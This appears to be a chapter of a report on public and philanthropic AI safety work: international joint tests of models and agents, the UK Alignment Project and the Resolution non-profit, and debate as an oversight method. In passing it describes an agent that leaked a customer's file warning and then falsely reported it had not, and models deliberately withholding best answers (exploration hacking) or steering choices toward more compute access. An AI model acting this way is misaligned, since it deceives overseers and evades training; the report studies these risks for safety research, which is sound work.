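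A university team with an ordinary grant for open research can change its method and publish a failure, but a contractor working for the AI Office has to deliver a test that officials can use on models already on the market. The result also has to withstand scrutiny from companies that might lose European customers and so have good reason to look for mistakes.

Secrecy is useful in such a test because a developer could train a model to handle published questions safely without making it any safer on similar ones. But secrecy also means that outside researchers can't check the questions for errors, and that other governments may pay for the same work again. In the TrojAI programme, NIST dealt with this by hiding its test models while teams were competing and releasing many of them later. A regulator could likewise release its tests, but only once it no longer needed them.

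The EU funds open research mainly through grants from Horizon Europe, its general research programme. Universities and companies, usually from several countries, apply together to study a question within a theme that the Commission has published. They own their results and must make their papers free to read. These grants suit work on new alignment methods better than the tender does. They would not help the AI Office much with a newly released model, because officials cannot tell a grant holder to drop its plans and test that model.

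### Institutes in the Asia-Pacific

Asia-Pacific governments mostly built on existing organisations. Singapore based its institute at Nanyang Technological University, South Korea in a state-funded electronics laboratory, and Japan in a government agency that promotes information technology. Australia joined the international tests before it had an institute. Its early contribution came from researchers at Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

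Singapore has been the most active of the four in the joint tests, and its institute has led or helped to lead every one so far. The institute uses Moonshot, a free software toolkit, to run evaluations. In 2026 it brought together people from 14 countries to look for data leaks in AI applications, in English and regional languages. It found that the applications' security was inconsistent and their protections inadequate across languages. The institute also published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which emphasises managing the risks of AI agents.

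Japan's main documented contribution drew on academic work. The National Institute of Informatics, a Japanese research institute, had developed AnswerCarefully, a set of sensitive questions, and the network used 48 of them in its language test. Japan's AI safety institute helped to translate the test material for other countries. South Korea has concentrated more on how a test's design affects its results, including in a joint study with Singapore.

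China is not a member of the network. In early 2025 several Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without Chinese participation.

### The international network's first tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

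The members have published three joint tests, the last of which had two parts.

| Date | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three benchmarks | School mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Responding safely to prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, and to attempts to get past safeguards; separate cyber tests |
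| July 2025, everyday risks | Two unnamed models | 9 | 156 agent tasks per language, on fraud and data leaks |
| July 2025, cyber | Two unnamed open models | n/a | 119 hacking puzzles |

In 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested a model together to practise running the same test, though they knew that some of the benchmarks were already too easy. They met weekly and recorded the choices they made, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. On the general knowledge questions, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

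For the language test in February 2025, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. Singapore ran them on both models, and a third model judged the answers, followed by people from the participating institutes. These people rated an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, especially against attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Privacy was an exception. One model's share of acceptable answers about privacy was roughly 14 percentage points lower in English than in the best other language.

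The AI judge was less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. Many disagreements involved answers that started with a warning but then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named person could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

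It is hard to tell how much of the variation came from the AI judge, because most languages had only a few reviewers and different institutes reviewed different languages. A high rate of disagreement in Japanese, for example, could mean that the judge handled Japanese poorly or that Japan's reviewers were stricter. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the differences between verdicts in English and in other languages reflected real differences in the models' responses. This makes the safety comparison more credible, but it does not show how good the judge was.

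### From chatbots to agents

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which a user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity, and others in which a harmless request carried a hidden risk. For example, an agent asked to post messages from a file might not notice that one contained a password. Some files and websites contained instructions from an attacker. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not defraud anyone.

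Depending on the language, the larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These rates are much lower than in the chatbot test. An agent failed if it behaved dangerously, but also if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools, so the pass rate reflects competence as well as safety. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. With 156 tasks in each language, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

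Judging the agents was also harder. One AI judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. For most kinds of task, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges sometimes misinterpreted the request itself. For example, they classed as harmless a task that told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account.

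France pointed out that the judges did not need to decide which tasks were malicious, because the researchers already knew. It wrote new instructions for judging only how the agent had behaved. South Korea varied the models and found that larger ones generally passed more often. It also changed the *temperature*, which controls how varied a model's output is, and found no significant effect.

#### What affects a cyber score

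Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests. They used AISI's Inspect software and tried to give two models the same tools and limits, then changed one condition at a time. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the tools had no significant effect. Higher temperatures worsened one model's results but not the other's, possibly because the second model had extra settings that limited how varied its output could be. Two laboratories that report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore have run rather different tests.

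Larger token budgets did not help much either. One model used up its 2.5-million-token budget in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but doubling the budget barely improved its results. Both models had stopped improving much before they reached 1 million tokens. Newer models can benefit from far larger budgets, as AISI found with its Zero Energy network.

The way of counting successes also matters. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 57% of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and for the other model the figure was 49%. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle each time it tries. One country might report the average success rate, which would be 30%. Another might give it ten attempts and count the puzzle as solved if any of them worked. The chance of that is

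1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

Both figures would be correct. A company can use the average to estimate how often an assistant will work, while the second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

### The same scenarios in Singapore and South Korea

After the language test, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* recommended using a common software environment, which makes joint testing more efficient. It also hides any errors it causes, because everyone gets the same ones. In a later test, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes agreed on 12 scenarios and a set of scoring rules, but each built its own system for running the test.

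The scenarios were ordinary office tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, and no attacker was involved. Each institute ran three models ten times on each scenario. Another model played the user and judged the results by answering yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had done the task correctly and protected private information. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent met every requirement for both correctness and privacy.

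| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Most of the results are close, and Model B came first in every case. The large gap for Model B on Singapore's scenarios came from how often it completed the job correctly. It did so in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's system, the highest rate of the three models, but in only 35.0% in South Korea's, the lowest. It protected private information almost perfectly in both systems. A buyer choosing the most capable assistant could have picked a different model depending on which institute ran the test.

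The systems differed in several ways that might explain this. In South Korea's version, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question, while in Singapore's the agent and the simulated user took turns speaking. South Korea connected some tasks to a live messaging service, while Singapore used imitations. The two institutes also set different limits on run length. Baek and colleagues do not isolate the effect of each choice, so the study gives stronger evidence that these details matter than it does about which matter most.

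On South Korea's scenarios, 17 of the 180 runs in Singapore's system reached the limit, and the institutes left them out of the calculation. Counting them as failures would have lowered Model B's score from 36.4% to 33.3% and put all three models' scores within 2 percentage points of South Korea's. Excluding the unfinished runs therefore accounts for most of the gap on those scenarios.

The study also found that agents often completed the task but mishandled information along the way. In one refund case, an agent recognised that only a supervisor should see a warning on the customer's file. It then told the customer about the warning and falsely reported that it had not, so someone who read only the final report would have missed the leak.

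### Who does the testing

The members have not shared the work evenly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three joint tests.

| Member | Tests with a recorded role | Tests it led or helped to lead | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
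| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya checked answers in Kiswahili for the language test, then took on a larger role in the agent test, writing ten new tasks on phishing and other fraud. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues argue that contributing to a test in this way does not give a country the means to run one itself, or to decide which risks matter most.

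Money does not fully explain the pattern, because Canada is rich and had a role similar to Kenya's. The published records don't show whether either country wanted to run the models, and they may omit some roles. The concern is more convincing for scoring. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, and Kenya, whose reviewers were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, had little control over how the judges worked.

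Adan and colleagues found no further joint test by October 2026. The network has turned more towards written guidance. Its members met in Seoul during a machine learning conference in 2026 and completed their first guide for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, get the best performance from a model and keep settings and scoring comparable. The members plan more guidance, particularly on agents.

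The network's members have different aims for it. NIST (2026) wrote that the US center would "advocate for U.S. interests" there, as well as for rigorous measurement. Members also have different needs for openness. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can about their aims and methods, withholding only details that would help an attacker or spoil a test. The European Commission may have to withhold more because it will use its tests to enforce the law.

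## The Alignment Project, a fund shared by governments, companies and charities, from 2025

AISI leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research to which Canada and Australia contribute. AISI launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and AISI had chosen 60 projects. AISI promised a second round that summer but later backed away from it. AISI's chief scientist left to help start a non-profit with several times as much money as the fund.

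### Two smaller schemes

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, paid for research into how society can cope with AI's failures and misuse. Britain announced it at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the scheme received more than 300 applications. UKRI organised the review, in which more than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. AISI picked 20 projects and gave each up to £200,000, or at most £4 million in total.

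Few of these projects were about alignment. Researchers at the University of Nottingham studied how to investigate and learn from accidents involving AI. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, led a project on AI in hazardous industries. An Oxford project on how AI systems should make hard choices was probably the closest to alignment.

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, was closer to AISI's own work. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyber attacks, misuse and weak safeguards, and researchers at universities and non-profits in any country could apply. According to the official listing, *AISI Challenge Fund*, an applicant first sends a statement of eligibility and an expression of interest with an outline of the idea and a rough budget. AISI replies within four weeks. If it likes the idea, it assigns one of its own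 researchers as a sponsor, who usually spends two weeks helping the applicant turn the outline into a full application. AISI decides within another four weeks, so the whole process should take about ten weeks. Both sides then sign a grant agreement, and the project starts within a month. The recipient reports on progress and spending and meets AISI regularly.

At first, AISI paid only when a project was complete. Three months after the launch, when it had received more than a hundred applications, it switched to monthly payments in arrears because possible applicants had raised concerns, according to AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. Under the original rule, a recipient spending £20,000 a month on a six-month project would have had to cover all £120,000 before receiving anything.

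Monthly payment only partly solves this problem. Under DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* for the Alignment Project, the recipient claims each month's costs by the tenth working day of the next month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. A project that started in January might receive its first £20,000 in mid-March, after spending about £50,000. A university can usually cover the gap, but a small charity may not be able to. AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

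### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project offers larger grants, usually between £50,000 and £1 million, and accepts applications from companies as well as universities and non-profits. At the launch on 30 July 2025, the UK government also promised computing credits from Amazon and private investment for start-ups working on alignment.

Six more partners joined in February 2026, including OpenAI and Microsoft. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the additional money at £12 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million is nearly half of that and about a fifth of the £27 million total. The table lists the partners and the amounts in the public announcements.

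| Type of partner | Partner | Amount announced |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and public funders | AISI, UKRI, ARIA, the Canadian institute and Australia's AI Safety Institute | No separate figures |
| Companies | OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Companies | Anthropic and Microsoft | No separate figures |
| Charities and private funds | CIFAR | C$1 million, for four Canadian projects |
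| Charities and private funds | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures | No separate figures |

CIFAR's contribution may really be Canadian government money, since CIFAR manages the academic half of the Canadian institute's programme.

It is hard to tell how much of the £27 million is cash. It is unclear from the announcements whether the total includes Amazon's credits, which are an in-kind contribution. If it does, at most about £22 million is cash. The figure could be lower, because AISI has also arranged computing from other providers, and its site offers credits for using AI models. Some of the total may be venture capital. The government calls OpenAI's contribution "funding", which suggests cash.

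Most of the money has no named source. OpenAI, Amazon and CIFAR together account for about £11 million, so at least £16 million must have come from the other partners. These figures are not enough to work out how much British taxpayers contributed to the fund, which their government leads.

The fund has seven outside advisers, whose published role is to guide its research focus, not to choose projects. They include Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, who have both won the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. Others come from cognitive science, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. AISI's rules required it to consider conflicts of interest, but it would help to know whether Bengio had any part in the decision.

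### From 800 applications to 60 projects

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit an expression of interest. AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week later, according to the official listing, also called *The Alignment Project*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If it kept to this schedule, it had to assess about 160 applications every working day.

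Applications had to meet all five of AISI's criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability to do the work, and "actionability", meaning that the results should be clear and useful in practice. AISI shortlisted 101 applications, and those teams then had about four weeks to improve their plans and budgets with an AISI sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final versions. Sponsors could not sit on the assessment panel because they might have favoured proposals they had helped to write.

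The table compares the two schemes for which AISI has published full selection numbers. The true success rates are slightly lower than those shown, because AISI reports only "over" 300 and "over" 800 applications.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 300 | 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 (27%) | 101 (13%) |
| Funded | 20 (24% of the shortlist) | 60 (59% of the shortlist) |
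| Overall success rate | 6.7% | 7.5% |

The overall success rates are similar, but the Alignment Project rejected far more applicants at the start. This saved about 700 teams from writing a full proposal and let AISI's sponsors concentrate on teams with a good chance of success. It also meant that assessors decided most cases from a short outline, in their quickest assessment. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback.

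The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects came from eight countries, so applicants from at least 34 countries received no funding. The announcements do not show whether this reflects the quality of the applications, the funders' restrictions or something else.

The average is £450,000 per project (£27 million across 60 projects), more than twice the maximum grant under either earlier scheme. This is only a rough guide. If the total includes £5 million of Amazon's credits, the average in cash is about £370,000. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so a few large ones could also have pulled the average well above the typical grant.

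AISI suggested that projects last 6 to 24 months across the fund as a whole, but only 4 to 6 months if AISI funded them directly. That is very short for alignment research, and a university could easily take half that time to hire someone. When an applicant raised this problem, AISI replied that teams could include time for recruitment in their plans. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the agreement would end.

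Unlike ordinary research council grants, Alignment Project grants cover all eligible costs, including overheads such as rent. They do not cover training or equipment that a team would mainly use after the project. They can pay a PhD student for work on the project but cannot fund a full four-year degree.

### How well experts can rank proposals

About 7.5% of applications succeed, so a lot depends on whether reviewers can tell the best proposals from merely good ones. A study from Anthropic suggests that even specialists find this difficult. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) set out to measure how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They needed human judgements for comparison, but had trouble finding proposals on which experts agreed.

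Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals from an Anthropic research fellowship. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out questions that could have inspired those proposals, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in two pairs, and then revised their scores.

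The study then checked whether each researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair's members. Random choices would have matched half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion did not improve this. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher still felt strongly confident after the discussion, which was true of 65 of the 353 comparisons. Agreement rose further, to 83%, when the researcher's scores also differed by at least two points, but only 19 comparisons met both conditions. For the final test, Baig and colleagues applied both conditions and also compared proposals written for different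 questions, which gave 92 pairs. They estimate that experts agree 77% of the time on these pairs.

In a simple model, two independent panels each choose 60 of the same 800 applications, and both panels' scores follow a bell curve. If the panels agree on which application is better in 68% of pairs, they will choose only about 19 of the same projects. If they agree in 53% of pairs, they will share about 6, compared with 4 or 5 if both drew lots. Under these assumptions, most of the winners would owe their grants partly to which panel they got.

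The Alignment Project's reviewers probably did better than this. One AI model wrote all the proposals in the study, so they may have varied less in quality than 800 applications from different teams. The researchers judging them had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, and knew nothing about who would do the work. One reader of *TASTE*, the Anthropic Fellows Program's LessWrong version of the study, objected that this was not enough for a considered opinion. AISI's final reviewers had detailed plans and budgets, but its first cut relied on short outlines and, if it kept to the timetable, took only a week, so the study is more relevant to that stage.

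Agreement among reviewers also does not show that their judgements are accurate. Nobody carried out the research in the 135 proposals to see which produced the most useful results, and an unusual idea that divides reviewers may still be a good one. A funder could allow for this uncertainty by funding the clear favourites and drawing lots among the proposals its reviewers cannot rank. It could also make more, smaller grants, although these would be too small for some alignment experiments.

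Asking AI models to do the ranking would not solve the problem yet. The best model in the August study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choices on 60% of the 92 pairs at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at a low one. The other models did no better than guessing, within the margin of error, even though two of them, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test does not reliably show which model is best.

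### The missing second round

In February 2026, AISI and the government both promised that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had posted a notice on the fund's site, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI gave no reason. It expected to run other grant programmes for academics, but named no replacement and gave no date or budget.

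AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a future round, so the change affected about 740 rejected applications. It also disadvantaged teams that had won grants. A researcher with a promising result after a six-month grant can ask for more money, but AISI does not guarantee any.

Staffing is one possible explanation. By August, several people who had run the fund were working elsewhere. The timing fits, but a shortage of money or a change in AISI's priorities could also explain it. The fund's site still offered grant-holders help from AISI's alignment team.

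### Irving's move to Resolution

In June 2026, members of AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, an organisation that studies how neural networks learn, started a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It launched as Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution because a friend had just started a software verification company called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

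Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist and spoke for the Alignment Project at its launch, is now co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Two of Resolution's other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also came from AISI's alignment team, and other members of the team followed.

Resolution argues that AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear, which gives little reason to expect that a much more capable system will behave well where nobody can test it. It wants stronger reasons for confidence before anyone trains such a system. For example, its researchers hope to prove that a training method such as debate reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to an acceptable level, given enough training and data. They plan to prove this under simplifying assumptions, since they do not expect to prove it for real neural networks,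 and then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them better access to models. They wrote that they chose to stay independent partly because they "might need to yell" if their research shows that alignment is harder than companies hope.

Resolution's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the charity formerly called Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the NSF programme in 2023. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the charity has committed $108 million and will add $52 million if Resolution hires successfully and needs the extra computing. Confirming the grant took six weeks from the first conversation. The Alignment Project took nearly seven months from opening applications to announcing its awards, although it had planned to tell applicants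 in November.

At about $1.35 to the pound, the full grant is worth £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. The $108 million alone is about three times that total, and the conditional $52 million, about £39 million, is more than AISI and its partners divided among 60 projects. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports another grant, of $36 million to Redwood Research in November 2025, which is close to the Alignment Project's total.

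These totals do not show how much research each will buy. Resolution's announcement gives no period for the grant. The organisation plans to pay its staff well above academic rates and spend heavily on computing, and it aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The Alignment Project's grants mostly support people whose universities already provide an office, colleagues and often a permanent job.

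The Alignment Project and Resolution also diversify their research differently. The Alignment Project gave moderate sums to teams that mostly work separately, in fields from mathematics to economics. Resolution argues that alignment research needs people from different fields to talk constantly, because groups that exchange ideas only every six months will have time for only a few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away. It plans to give several research directors wide freedom, which would preserve some variety. It has since added a team for agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a Resolution researcher doubts that the work will help much if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers slowing the race towards it a higher priority.

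The Alignment Project has 60 separate grants, so a few poor choices matter less. Resolution depends on a single funder and the judgement of one leadership team, and its founders admit that all their approaches could fail. It has a small budget for grants to outside researchers and wants more donors once it can show results.

Resolution also expects AI systems to do much of the research. Its founders believe that models can now run experiments and make some progress on theory, but lack the best researchers' sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Baig and colleagues' results support that doubt, since most models could not reliably pick the proposals that experts preferred. Resolution plans to have experienced people choose the research directions, and to use proofs and experiments to catch the models' mistakes.

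This increases demand for senior researchers, who are already scarce. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage, and it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. The Alignment Project had invited researchers new to the field, although it told career changers they were less likely to win a grant without evidence of relevant work.

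## The research questions the Alignment Project chose to fund

UK AISI wanted mathematicians, economists and other newcomers to apply to the Alignment Project, so it published a research agenda they could use, *Our priority research areas*. The agenda sets applicants two challenges. The first, usually called AI control, is to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems try to. The second is to design systems that do not attempt such actions at all. Much of the agenda's most detailed material on this second challenge is theoretical.

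### An agenda arranged by discipline

AISI sorted its questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Complexity theory (the study of how much computing a problem requires) and information theory come early, and the design of tests for existing models comes much later. AISI advised readers to go straight to their own field, where they would find a short reading list and open problems described in familiar terms. A complexity theorist could start work on one of these problems without first learning how companies train chatbots.

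The drawback is that some problems belong to several disciplines. A theorist may prove that a training method works under conditions no engineer can create, while an experimenter may show that it works on today's models without knowing why. To cover both theory and experiment, AISI included some methods in more than one part of the agenda.

UK AISI also chose areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated. It warned that a section's length did not indicate its importance, because staff had written more about the subjects they knew. They knew most about debate, which Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, had helped to propose in 2018. Applicants could suggest other topics, but a funder is probably better at judging and supporting proposals about its favourite method.

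### How debate is meant to work

Debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, the use of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that both systems learn to win by arguing honestly.

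Suppose a judge must decide whether 1,024 payments add up to £5 million, but has time to check only one receipt. One AI system, the claimant, says they do. The other, the challenger, has added them up and found only £4.9 million. The claimant must then give a total for each half of the list. If the two totals do not add up to £5 million, the claimant loses immediately. If they do, at least one must be wrong, so the challenger picks a wrong one and the claimant must divide that half in the same way.

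After ten rounds only one payment is left, and the judge compares it with the receipt. If the original total was false, the challenger can always steer the debate to a false entry. If it was true, an honest claimant can answer every question correctly. The judge does only ten simple additions and checks one receipt, and a list of a million payments would add only about ten rounds.

In a more general version of this argument, from complexity theory, the judge can do only a moderate amount of computing, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A single adviser can convince such a judge of the answer to any problem in the class NP, where every "yes" has a short proof. For example, a completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution, and anyone can quickly check that it follows the rules.

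A larger class, PSPACE, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many questions about who can force a win in a board game. A winning plan needs an answer to every possible reply, so it may be far too long to write down. But if two perfect players play the game to the end, a judge who knows only the rules can tell from the result who can force a win. The judge has to watch only one game, even if ten possible moves at each of 12 turns make a trillion games possible.

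A debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains many problems outside NP, although nobody has proved it. By analogy, this suggests that a judge could supervise systems that solve much harder problems than the judge can. But the analogy assumes perfect play, which may take an impossible amount of computing, and a judge who never makes a mistake when deciding the outcome.

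### When neither side can find the flaw

In the ledger example, the challenger had added up the payments. Suppose instead that it can tell the total is wrong from the general look of the accounts, as an experienced auditor might, but does not know which payment is false. It then has to guess at every round, and has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false entry. The claimant wins almost every time, even if it does not know where the error is either.

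In what researchers call the *obfuscated arguments* problem, a dishonest system can produce a long argument in which every step looks plausible, while an honest one would need an enormous amount of computing to find the mistake. Training would then reward long, confusing arguments. An earlier proposal was to let the debaters cross-examine each other. This can expose a debater that is hiding something it knows, but it helps much less when neither side knows where the flaw is.

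### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different game in 2025. One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and objects that its probability is too high or too low. The two systems repeat the process on that claim until they reach a claim the judge can check.

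Suppose the prover claims that a medicine is safe and offers five independent studies as evidence. The claim is justified only if at least three of them are sound. Three are flawed, but neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each study a 40% chance of being sound. The chance that at least three are sound is then about 32%, so the judge should not accept the claim.

The prover may object that one of the studies deserves more than 40%. In a simplified scoring rule, it gains 0.6 points if the judge finds the study sound and loses 0.4 if not. Since it can only pick at random, its average gain is

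(0.4 × 0.6) − (0.6 × 0.4) = 0

The prover gains nothing from an argument it does not understand. If all five studies were sound and the prover knew it, it would gain 0.6 points whichever study it chose. Over many rounds of training, the estimator would learn to give such studies higher probabilities. The estimator never has to find the flaw, a requirement that made the challenger's job impossible in the ledger debate.

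#### Where the proofs stop

Prover-estimator debate would not solve the ledger problem. The total is right only if all 1,024 entries are, so an estimator that gives each entry a 99.9% chance of being right gives the total a 36% chance. An honest prover with perfect accounts could show only that one of these estimates was a tenth of a percentage point too low. The proofs therefore require *stability*, meaning that small errors in judging the parts must not greatly change the conclusion. The claim based on five studies meets this condition fairly well, because lowering each study's chance of being sound from 100% to 90% reduces the chance that at least three are sound only to 99.1%. If the claim needed all five to be sound, the chance would fall to 59%.

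UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* acknowledges that most real arguments contain at least one unstable step. For example, the prover may misunderstand the question before it presents any evidence. The existing theorems avoid this problem by assuming that everyone already knows the right answer at the unstable steps, which is unrealistic for a debate in ordinary language.

The calculation also relies on the studies being independent. If all five used the same instrument and it had a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance of a wrong conclusion would be 10% instead of 0.9%. An AI system might present many pieces of evidence that seem separate but come from one source. UK AISI has a similar concern about human judges, whose biases tend to point in the same direction, so a larger panel would not cancel them out.

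The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The estimator needs more than the prover, and the proof that a good enough estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm. Part of the prover's work also grows by a factor of 2^q. If q is the number of smaller claims in a step, that factor is 32 for five claims and about a million for 20. AISI suspects that some exponential growth in computation is unavoidable in general, and asked applicants either to prove this or to find realistic assumptions under which it can be avoided.

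Even a good game might not train an honest system. In *exploration hacking*, a model deliberately avoids giving its best answers, so training can't reinforce them. The theorems describe an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Resolution, Irving's new organisation, points out that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria.

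### Other problems for theorists

Some tasks have many acceptable answers, and a misaligned model could choose the one that best serves its own aims. For example, if a developer asks for a research plan and a thousand plans are equally good, the model might pick the one that gives future models the most access to the company's computers. Researchers call this *exploitable search* and want methods that force the model to choose at random among the good answers.

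AISI asked for a way to restrict the substance of a plan, because the model could get around a restriction on wording. For example, the developer could accept only plans with a particular hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. But if there were 1,000 possible codes, the model could find a match by rewording its preferred plan about 1,000 times.

The agenda also covers backdoors, the subject of IARPA's TrojAI programme. AISI asks complexity theorists when any defence is possible, since some backdoors may be undetectable until somebody uses the trigger. If they proved that no detector can work, a government could at least stop funding detectors and look for other safeguards.

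### Scientist AI

The UK AI Security Institute picked three of its 60 awards to show the portfolio's range. Of these, Scientist AI, a project at Bengio's non-profit LawZero, is the closest to debate. LawZero wants to build a system that explains the world but has no goals of its own.

Part of the work concerns training data. An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies and sales talk. LawZero's "contextualization" system tracks where a statement came from and how trustworthy it is. For example, it might record that an advertisement claims a supplement cures insomnia. A model could learn this true statement about the advertisement without learning that the supplement works or that making such claims is a good way to achieve a goal.

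The system also has two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little *agency* as possible, meaning it should not pursue its own goals. A checker with goals might approve a false hypothesis to get people to act in ways that served those goals.

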